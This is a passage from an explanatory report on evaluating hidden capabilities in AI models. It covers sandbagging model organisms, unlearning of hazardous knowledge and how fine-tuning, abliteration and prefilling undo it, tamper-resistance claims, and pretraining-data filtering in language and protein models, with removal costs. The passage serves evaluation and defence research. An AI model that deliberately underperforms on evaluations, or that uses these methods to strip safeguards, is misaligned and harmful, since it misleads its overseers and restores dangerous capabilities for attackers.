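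Real hidden abilities may be harder to bring out than password-locked ones. A password lock can be a simple rule, whereas an ordinary model may fail to show an ability for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the strong model specifically on most of the tasks, which may have made the hidden skills unusually prominent.

Two of their own results suggest the locks were fairly shallow. On two of the four tasks, training a locked model on more of the weak answers slightly raised its accuracy, which should not happen if the lock is secure. They also built very small models, with 18 million parameters, that learned the lock from the start of training instead of afterwards. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still only a small number.

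### Newer locks and newer ways round them

Researchers have used locked models to study sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations, found that training on correct demonstrations restored the full performance of models built to underperform. But the training sometimes also raised the scores of ordinary models, so an evaluator who treats every rise as a sign of sandbagging will get false positives.

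Two papers from 2026 try to recover hidden abilities by changing a model's internal activity as it runs, without further training. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* put four kinds of lock into three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recovered the hidden abilities in the cases where its theory predicted it would. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* covers a wider range of models, including eleven with password locks and one trained through reinforcement learning to underperform when cued that it was being evaluated. It reports that its method did about as well as fine-tuning.

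The comparison with fine-tuning is not quite even, because the grafting method needs the password for its password-locked models and fine-tuning on demonstrations does not. Grafting copies patterns of activity that the researchers recorded with the password in place, and an evaluator who doesn't have the password can't record them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also notes that someone who knows the password has no need for elicitation, and instead uses a condition that brings back only part of the ability.

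All three papers also test a stronger lock, circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers. The grafting paper describes circuit breaking as the limit of what its method can withstand. It is a more realistic test than a simple password lock because several methods for removing hazardous knowledge also work by disturbing internal activity. The three papers' methods leave the weights unchanged, but they require access to the model's internal activity, so an evaluator who can only send prompts can't use them.

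### Counting the information that training adds

Locked models help researchers compare elicitation methods, but researchers can't use them to tell whether a gain in another model was recovered or taught. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model takes from its training data. A very small amount should be enough if the capability is latent, but the data must supply much more if the model has to learn it.

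They measure this by how surprising the model finds each training answer before it trains on that answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, the surprise is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. Let *s*<sub>i</sub> be the surprise at example *i*, and let *L* be the finished model's average surprise on new examples of the same kind. The excess description length is

EDL = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *L*) + (*s*<sub>2</sub> − *L*) + … + (*s*<sub>n</sub> − *L*).

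This measure adds up how much worse the model was at each point in training than it was at the end. Training on random answers produces a value close to zero, because the model learns nothing from them that helps with new examples.

Two hypothetical models answer questions with four options. Both start by guessing, which means 2 bits of surprise per question, and finish at 0.3 bits, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 81%. The first model reaches 0.3 bits after a single example, so its EDL is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 bits. The second improves evenly over 1,000 examples, so its excess averages 0.85 bits per example and its EDL is about 850 bits. Accuracy scores before and after training would be the same for both models, but the first almost certainly knew the answers already.

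Experiments in *Bits That Count* are consistent with this. When training elicited an existing capability, a few bits of information from a single example were often enough to reach a large fraction of the model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of parameters trained instead of the amount of data. In models with billions of parameters, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen ones, too few to store much new knowledge, could recover up to half of the performance gap the researchers were trying to close.

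This approach is promising for evaluators who hold the weights, since they can record the surprise at every step of their own fine-tuning. But EDL depends on the training method as well as the model. If the method is inefficient, a latent capability may take many examples to appear and so look newly taught, which makes a low EDL more informative than a high one.

### Hazardous knowledge and unlearning

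For dangerous subjects, the question of what remains in the weights comes up most often after unlearning, which is training meant to erase particular knowledge from a model. Developers hope unlearning will be safer than training the model to refuse, because a model that has really lost the knowledge can't reveal it, however someone asks.

Much of this research uses WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that FAR.AI's safety gap toolkit also relies on. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to measure hazardous knowledge and test methods of unlearning it. The edition they describe has 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Specialists wrote them at a total cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

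Li and colleagues tested whether questions that are safe to publish are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, using 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive. Two models scored similarly on the public and private questions, both before and after unlearning.

Li and colleagues expect a model with a low score to lack the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They don't treat a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. Their interpretation of a low score holds only if the score reflects what is in the weights, and unlearning could lower the score without removing the knowledge.

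Their own unlearning method, CUT, has two aims. On hazardous text it pushes the model's internal activity towards what the model shows when told that it is a novice in the subject. On harmless text it keeps the activity close to the original, so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities. Training minimises

*F* + *aR*,

where *F* measures how far the model still is from the novice on hazardous text, *R* measures how much it has changed on harmless text, and *a* sets the balance between them.

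In the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B, this lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. But the method also removed a good deal of knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which shows how hard it is to separate dangerous knowledge from related ordinary knowledge.

Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge in two ways. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's internal activity, but these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answers to one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps against the original model but still failed after 2,500 steps against the unlearned one. They took the results as a sign that the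 knowledge was not merely hidden, but acknowledged that CUT does not prevent people from retraining an open model on that knowledge.

*K-Bench* (2026) separates unlearning methods that update the weights from those that intervene only while the model is running, for example by altering the input or the model's internal activity. The second kind leaves the weights unchanged, so it may suppress answers without affecting the underlying knowledge. Someone who has the weights could leave out the intervention, just as they could leave out a safety filter.

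### Training on some facts and testing others

Evaluators can check whether an unlearned model still holds the forgotten knowledge by training it on that subject and seeing how quickly the knowledge returns. But if the training material contains the test answers, the training may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by training the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

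Evaluators can check whether unlearning erased a set of facts by retraining the model on some of them and testing it on the rest. The facts must be independent, so that learning some doesn't make the others easier to guess. The years in which unrelated historical events took place are a good example. If unlearning erased all the facts, accuracy on the rest should stay at chance after retraining. If it rises, the information must have remained in the weights.

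A worked example with invented figures shows how to express the result. Suppose a model's accuracy on the held-out facts is 80% before unlearning, 30% after it, and 70% after retraining on other facts. Unlearning had removed 50 percentage points of accuracy and retraining brought back 40, so the share recovered is

(70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 80%.

Most of the knowledge the model seemed to have lost was only hidden. Unlearning may have erased the remaining 20%, or this round of training may have failed to bring it out.

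Deeb and Roger define complete removal strictly, using a question that nobody could answer by general reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the other answer been true. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero. No one can calculate this for a large model, so accuracy on held-out facts serves as an estimate.

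Deeb and Roger's main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods. One was RMU, a method from Li and colleagues that disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Deeb and Roger tested the methods on the dates of twentieth-century events, on groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and on a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. In each case they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

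Retraining brought accuracy close to its original level for all three collections. The recovery rate was at least 88% wherever unlearning had preserved the model's performance on other subjects. Deeb and Roger also tried much stronger unlearning on the historical dates, which reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects to 25%. Retraining still restored much of the model's knowledge of the dates.

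The 88% is calculated differently from the 80% in the invented example. Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model in the example still scored 80% after retraining, their measure would give 70 / 80 = 87.5%. Even if retraining had no effect, it would give 30 / 80 = 37.5%, because the unlearned model already got 30% of the questions right. Their measure therefore makes the recovery look somewhat more complete than the share of lost accuracy regained would, but the 88% still implies that most of the knowledge had survived.

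To check that retraining wasn't teaching the model the held-out answers, the researchers randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never seen these facts scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birth years after training on the others, so retraining did little to improve answers about facts that weren't already in the weights. This control makes the experiment much more convincing than an ordinary before-and-after comparison.

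The made-up birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning, also produced a different result from the other facts. Two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Knowledge that a model learns late in training seems easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then erase them may therefore overstate how well unlearning would work on real hazardous knowledge.

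A high recovery rate is strong evidence that unlearning failed, but a low rate doesn't prove it succeeded. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case of this kind by training a model to hide certain people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35% after unlearning, and retraining raised it to 83%. They aren't sure how well this artificial case represents hiding that arises in other ways.

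The test also doesn't work for skills. Someone who learns to write one program gets better at writing others, so coding is hard to divide into independent parts. Much the same is true of finding weaknesses in software or correcting a laboratory protocol. So the test can't show how much of the gain in OpenAI's gpt-oss study came from training in biology. It is better suited to checking a developer's claim that a model doesn't know certain facts, whether the developer used unlearning or filtered the pretraining data.

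### How quickly unlearning comes undone

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* reports a much larger comparison. Zora Che and colleagues tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from 65 unlearned models, all derived from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They applied eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions from each during training, and added one model that another group had published.

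They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the input, by searching for prompts that would bring out the knowledge. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its internal activity or changing its weights. The table gives the results for the best version from each unlearning method. The original model got 70% of the WMDP biology questions right and scored 7.8 out of 10 on a test of conversation. The last column applies the formula from the worked example above to the reported accuracies.

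| Unlearning method | Conversation score | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after best tampering attack | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 1.3 | 25% | 67% | 93% |
| RMU | 6.8 | 26% | 57% | 70% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 7.1 | 32% | 64% | 84% |
| Representation Noising | 7.1 | 29% | 65% | 88% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 7.6 | 24% | 71% | 102% |
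| Representation Rerouting | 7.6 | 26% | 66% | 91% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 1.2 | 28% | 36% | 19% |
| PullBack & proJect | 7.8 | 31% | 64% | 85% |

All the methods made the model appear to have almost no knowledge of the subject, but all except one lost most of that effect under attack. The exception, Tamper Attack Resistance, had damaged the model so badly that it had difficulty producing fluent text.

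The fine-tuning attacks were also very quick, taking at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

This experiment doesn't separate recovering from teaching as clearly as Deeb and Roger's does. The most effective attacks trained the models on biology papers, in some cases from the same collection used for the unlearning, so some of the gain could have come from learning the material again. The original model improved by only one point under the best tampering attack, but that doesn't rule out reteaching, because the original already knew most of what the papers could have taught the others.

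The speed of the recovery is better evidence, because 128 examples are unlikely to contain the answers to most of a test with more than a thousand questions. Together with Deeb and Roger's results on independent facts, this makes recovery the more likely explanation for most of the gain. Other attacks in the study used general text instead of biology papers. An evaluator who wants to minimise reteaching can do the same, since any improvement from unrelated text is unlikely to come from new knowledge of biology.

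### Using tampering to predict other attacks

Che and colleagues also propose using tampering to test closed models. An evaluator can try only a few prompts, and somebody may later find a better one. If fine-tuning recovers at least as much capability as any prompt would, it can provide a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve.

To test this, the researchers compared two kinds of fine-tuning with the five attacks that changed only the input. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five. The UK AI Security Institute then added its own attack, which it had kept secret from the researchers outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the models.

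The second comparison is more relevant, because a future attack will also be unfamiliar to the evaluator. It suggests that fine-tuning usually gives a cautious estimate, but did not for about one model in 13. Even this rate may not apply elsewhere, because the 65 models all came from the same original and many were successive versions from a single training run, so they are far from 65 independent tests. For the original model, which had not gone through unlearning, the best input attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack only 71%.

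Tampering can also help predict which models are most vulnerable. Models that regained more knowledge after training on unrelated text, or after some of their weights were removed, also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. Che and colleagues tried to predict the success of the best input attack from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used only input attacks, and rose modestly to 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks.

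They repeated the work with nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompting, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one method predicted success with the other.

For a closed model, the usefulness of this kind of estimate depends on whether fine-tuning recovered knowledge or taught it. People who can only send requests might use a prompt to bring out knowledge the model already has, so recovered knowledge counts toward the risk from them. Knowledge the evaluator added isn't in the version on the developer's servers, so counting it would overstate that risk. Someone who steals the weights can add the same knowledge, so the full score is the relevant one for theft.

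## Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

Refusal training and unlearning usually fail after a small amount of fine-tuning. Some researchers have tried to make safeguards last longer by training finished models to resist tampering. Others keep hazardous material out of the training data from the start. An evaluator who holds the weights can measure how much effort it takes to undo these safeguards.

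### Tamper resistance as a curve

To measure tamper resistance, an evaluator fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, pausing at intervals to test it. The evaluator then plots the model's performance on hazardous tasks against the effort so far, measured in training steps, tokens or dollars. The curve starts at the released model's score and, if the attack works, rises towards the score of a similar model that never had the safeguard.

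If *C*(*B*) is again the highest performance an attacker can get with budget *B*, the cost of reaching a chosen level of performance *t* is

*R*(*t*) = the smallest *B* for which *C*(*B*) ≥ *t*.

Suppose two safeguards each hold a model to 26% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and both models score 68% after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The first model exceeds 60% after 20 steps and the second after 800. Testing only before and after the attack would give the same results for both, although the second safeguard took 40 times as much training to undo.

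In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) criticise before-and-after tests for this reason. Their toolkit fine-tunes a model for 500 steps and tests it every 100. At each test, it multiplies the model's error rate on hazardous biology questions by its accuracy on general tests, and the final score is the area under the resulting curve. Among eleven models, a Llama 3 model with a tamper defence scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. Each test used only 100 questions, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The final score also doesn't show when a safeguard failed during fine-tuning, which an evaluator would want to know.

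Experiments can show only that removing a safeguard costs at most a certain amount. If the evaluator's best attack costs $80, a better one might cost $10. A developer who wants to claim that removal costs at least $80 has to rely on the failure of many cheaper attacks, which is weak evidence unless the search for such attacks was thorough.

Calling a safeguard "robust" means little without specifying the attacker's resources and the range of attacks the claim covers. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares such claims with the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer knows what skill, tools and time the rating assumes, and that it doesn't cover a burglar with an hour or unusual equipment.

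### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at a durable safeguard, called Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR first uses a form of unlearning to push the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random values. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the hazardous knowledge is harder to recover.

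Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks, most of them variations on fine-tuning, and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 training steps. They called it the first method robust under the testing they considered. Rosati and colleagues had published Representation Noising (RepNoise), which also pushes internal activity on harmful material towards noise. They reported that a model with this defence still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

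Later comparisons were less favourable. RepNoise lost most of its effect in Che and colleagues' tests of eight unlearning methods. TAR held up better, but its model had trouble writing fluent text. Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked their TAR model last of the eleven because its general abilities had collapsed. A model in this state is of little use to anyone, including an attacker.

### How small changes to the test undid the claims

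Qi and colleagues retested the published TAR and RepNoise models using attacks close to those the developers had claimed the models could withstand. For RepNoise, they used the original study's model, code, data, settings and grader. They changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed, and ran the attack five times with different random orders. This kind of randomness was enough to make both defences fail.

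Three other small changes also produced very different results:

- running the same attack with different training software;
- slightly altering the settings for fine-tuning;
- changing the template for the test questions.

Qi and colleagues tested TAR with four attacks from the original study and two of their own. Each lasted 1,000 steps, a fifth of the number TAR's developers had claimed it could withstand.

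Changing the template affects the measurement, while the other changes affect the attack. A model might regain the knowledge but still score badly because it handles one question format poorly, and an evaluator who uses only that format will think the safeguard has survived.

Randomness matters because an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average cost of a success is

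*c* / *p*.

An attack that costs $50 per attempt and works one time in five costs $250 per success on average. An evaluator who ran it once would probably see it fail, and one who averaged five runs might conclude that the safeguard mostly worked.

To test durability soundly, an evaluator therefore has to specify the attacker's resources and methods, then search within those limits. The evaluator should repeat each attack with different random seeds, vary the software and settings, use more than one question format, and report the most successful run as well as the average. The evaluator should also check for side effects on ordinary use, which Qi and colleagues found were easy to miss. They also found that scores on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, sometimes did not correlate with whether a model had actually lost certain categories of knowledge.

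They tested only two defences and accept that both might still make attacks harder in some cases. But the results are strong evidence against the original claims, because anyone able to run the original attacks could easily make such small changes.

### A newer defence and attacks that need no training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject after release. They argue that ordinary unlearning lowers the model's current score without making it harder to teach.

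In a preliminary experiment, researchers used a model with about 2 billion parameters that had not been trained on certain facts about 20 fictional authors. They applied existing unlearning methods using some of these facts, then fine-tuned the model on others. With the unlearning method RMU, the model could still learn the new facts despite a low initial score for reproducing them, which rose from 0.032 before fine-tuning to 0.257 afterwards.

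One defence relies on how the units inside a language model respond to their inputs. When a unit's input is far enough below zero, small changes in it have almost no effect on the output, so fine-tuning receives almost no signal through that unit. Before release, the developer trains a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject to find the units that change most. The developer then trains the original model to keep the inputs to those units well below zero when it processes material on that subject.

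Li, Wang and colleagues tested the defence against fine-tuning on new data from the forbidden subject, using WMDP and a collection of facts about invented authors. In several families of models, the defence resisted this fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods did. In their threat model, the attacker can choose the training objective and schedule, but an attack doesn't count as successful if it badly damages the model's ordinary abilities.

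It may be hard to block enough of the routes by which a model learns. In another preliminary experiment, the researchers completely blocked learning through the 10% of units in each layer that their search had selected. This reduced what the model learned by only 24%, so most of the learning must have used other units.

Their threat model also leaves out attacks without fine-tuning, which can take much less effort. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tested abliteration and prefilling (writing the beginning of the model's answer) on defences meant to survive fine-tuning. Success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tamper resistance should cover more than resistance to fine-tuning, because people running a model on their own machines can also manipulate its prompts or internal activity. An evaluator who tests only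 fine-tuning may therefore greatly overestimate the effort needed to get past a safeguard.

### Keeping hazardous text out of pretraining

Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to train the model on that material instead of drawing out what it learned in pretraining. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of experimental models. On a test of harmful capabilities, this reduced the models' margin over random guessing by 33%, while preserving their useful abilities.

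The most detailed evidence on whether such a safeguard survives fine-tuning comes from *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by researchers at UK AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using ordinary data for some and data without text related to biological threats for others.

The researchers' full filter first uses a list of keywords to flag documents that might be hazardous, then uses a small AI classifier to select which of these to remove. The classifier reviews fewer than 10% of documents, so filtering takes less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

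For the main part of pretraining, the researchers used only the keyword filter and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. They compared two filters in a shorter final stage of training. The stricter one again removed every document with enough keywords (9.36%), while the milder one also used the classifier and removed 4.96%. The keyword filter must have removed many harmless documents, but the models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

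The researchers tested the models' knowledge of hazardous biology with the WMDP biology questions, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version of the test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

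Before tampering, filtering was about as effective as circuit breaking, the method that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful material. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions but slightly worse when the models rated answers separately.

The difference became much larger when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't affect the filtered models' scores. Businesses that adapt open models are therefore less likely to remove a filter's effect by accident.

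Filtering's one notable weakness was against attacks on the models' internal activity, which were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test, though not when the models rated answers separately. The researchers suspect that the attacks raised scores by teaching the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, not knowledge of biology.

The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the models harder to teach. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores.

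### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asked with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the abstract in the prompt contained the answer, so combining the two safeguards protected against more kinds of attack. But no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and abstracts in the prompt.

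This matters less if the information is easy to find, since an attacker who can look it up may not need the model. It matters more for an attacker who has the right documents but can't understand or apply them. The test used short abstracts containing the answers, so it doesn't show how much a filtered model would help with the harder task of combining many documents into a working plan.

Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of harm than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing research that it can create durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxic language. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this may be because knowledge depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas toxic language doesn't require any specific knowledge. For cybersecurity,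 Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence, because the two use much of the same knowledge. Results also vary between developers, and Wallace and colleagues found the filter in gpt-oss ineffective.

### Filtering viruses from protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of sentences. During training, the software hides some of the amino acids and the model learns to predict them. Researchers use these models to study how proteins fold and how mutations affect them.

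In October 2026, researchers from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026). They treat these models as a distinct problem, partly because developers usually release the weights and because misuse could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The models are also smaller than frontier AI systems, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. The ones they studied take in protein sequences, not requests, so developers can't train them to refuse harmful requests.

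The usual safeguard for biological models has been to filter their training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning Evo 2, which is trained on genomes, on the missing data improved some of its dual-use abilities. But nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so Maiwald and colleagues trained their own filtered and unfiltered models.

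They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full training set had about 49.5 million protein sequences. They tested four filters, each broader than the one before:

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
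| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and close relatives of them | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The filters reduced performance on viral proteins far more than on other proteins. In the 650-million-parameter model, the broadest filter lowered the typical probability given to the correct amino acid by about 15% for viral proteins and changed it by less than 1% for others. The narrowest filter did almost two-thirds as much damage on viral proteins while removing only a fortieth as many sequences.

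Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, mainly because filtered models improved less with size on viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' rankings of mutation effects with laboratory results. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, a model trained without viral proteins gained only 36% as much skill on viral proteins as the unfiltered model, but 99% as much on other proteins. A third test, predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, showed a smaller loss on viral proteins of 2.8 percentage points in the largest model.

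These averages hide large differences between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss in the largest model, probably because the unfiltered models had learned the most about them. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened mutation predictions. Filtering made almost no difference to those predictions for the family that includes influenza. An evaluator who reported only the average would mislead readers about how much the filter limits a model's abilities with any particular virus.

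### Undoing the filter for less than $80

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. They measured computing in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) and assumed a price of $4 an hour for an H100, a common AI processor. The table gives their estimates for the broadest filter. The dollar figures for most model sizes were calculated from their hourly rate.

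| Parameters | Recovering prediction of amino acids | Recovering prediction of mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs (under $0.15) | under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs (about $1) | under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs ($14–15) | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs ($2–4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs ($47–79) | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs ($16–23) |

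The ranges reflect how often the researchers tested the models during fine-tuning. Average performance on viral proteins recovered at every model size, although scores on a few individual tests stayed somewhat below the unfiltered model's. The fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on other proteins, but this loss was about a tenth as large as the gain on viral proteins, so it would do little to deter an attacker.

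The larger models learned faster per step but had more to recover, so the total cost rose steeply with size. Maiwald and colleagues think this cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. It would have to increase greatly, since restoring the largest model they tested cost less than $80.

### Why the protein result is weaker

The protein study differs from *Deep Ignorance* mainly in the availability of data. Its cost figure excludes finding and preparing the sequences, which Maiwald and colleagues consider reasonable because most of the sequences are public. For language models, an attacker would have to collect and check suitable text. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expertise, but leaves the question of how data quality affects the attack's success to future research.

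The amount of computation doesn't explain the difference. One of the language-model attacks took about 13 exaFLOPs, using the standard approximation of six calculations per parameter per token, with 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens. That is slightly less than it took to restore the largest protein model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost about $50 if the attacker already had the data. *Deep Ignorance* itself says that 10,000 steps isn't a very large number, because anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

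The two studies also support different claims. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the alternatives, but all of them, including filtering, could still be easy to remove. The protein study tested how much fine-tuning a filtered model needed to fully match an unfiltered one, and found that a modest budget was enough. It did not compare filtering with other safeguards.

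The language-model result is less clear on this point. *Deep Ignorance* describes its models as resistant to attacks of up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues describe the same figure as the training needed to recover the lost performance. If the models still performed well below the unfiltered one when the attack ended, full recovery would cost more than $50.

The protein study also has limits. The researchers trained each model only once, used a single design, and stopped after 150,000 steps instead of the 500,000 used for the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing, so longer training might have left an attacker more to recover. Even without filtering, ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins. However, the researchers tried only one kind of attack, and a more efficient one might exist. None of the tests measured whether a model could help someone cause harm.

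The filter held up better when Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory data about non-viral proteins. The model regained some ability to predict viral mutations but stayed well behind an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning. Narrow filters also mostly affected performance on the virus families they removed, which suggests that models need data on a particular family to do well on it. Restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could therefore make a filter much harder to undo, but sequences that are already public are difficult to restrict.

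Skill is also becoming less of a barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists helping to remove safeguards from open biological models as one way language models could increase risk. It describes filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers, not stop them. If a coding agent can set up the fine-tuning, the total cost will fall closer to the $80 spent on computing.

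### Reporting the cost of removal

A refusal test measures the percentage of requests that the released model declines. Measuring the curve lets a government evaluator report what it would take to remove the safeguard, which is much more useful to an official deciding whether a filter is enough to justify releasing a model. For example, the largest protein model never refused anything, but the evaluator could still report that fine-tuning on public data restored its average performance on viral proteins for at most $79 in computing, not counting staff time.

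Evaluators should report the cost of defeating a safeguard along with the performance the attacker reached, the attacks they tried, and any damage to the model's other abilities. They should list the data and skill required separately, because a single dollar figure can make a safeguard look weaker or stronger than it is. Retraining a language model might cost $50 for someone who has the right documents and hundreds of times as much for someone who has to create them.

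Evaluators outside the developer rarely have an unfiltered version of a filtered model for comparison. Without one, they can still see hazardous performance rise during fine-tuning, but they can't tell how much of the filter's effect remains. They could ask the developer for a comparison model, which would be expensive to train at the frontier, or set a level of performance that they consider dangerous and report how much fine-tuning it takes to reach it.

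Only one attacker may need to pay to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, since others can download the modified version. A removal cost of $10,000 could deter many individuals from removing the safeguards themselves, but it would protect much less against a single group willing to spend the money and share the model.

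## Training a model towards the worst case: OpenAI's gpt-oss study

An attacker who has removed a model's refusals can then train it to be better at the harmful task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists undoing a model's safety training and fine-tuning it to perform better in harmful applications as separate threats.

OpenAI measured both effects in a study it published on 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss. To find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model, Wallace and colleagues trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They called this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Much stronger open-weight models have appeared since, so the scores are out of date, but other developers still draw on the method.

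### The assumed attacker and the High threshold

Wallace and colleagues considered a skilled attacker who has a seven-figure computing budget but can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To estimate what such an attacker could do, they used OpenAI's own software for reinforcement learning, which is probably better than anything most attackers have. They did not report how much computing they used, so it is unclear whether the same result would cost an attacker $10,000 or $5 million, or whether ten times as much training would have produced a more dangerous model.

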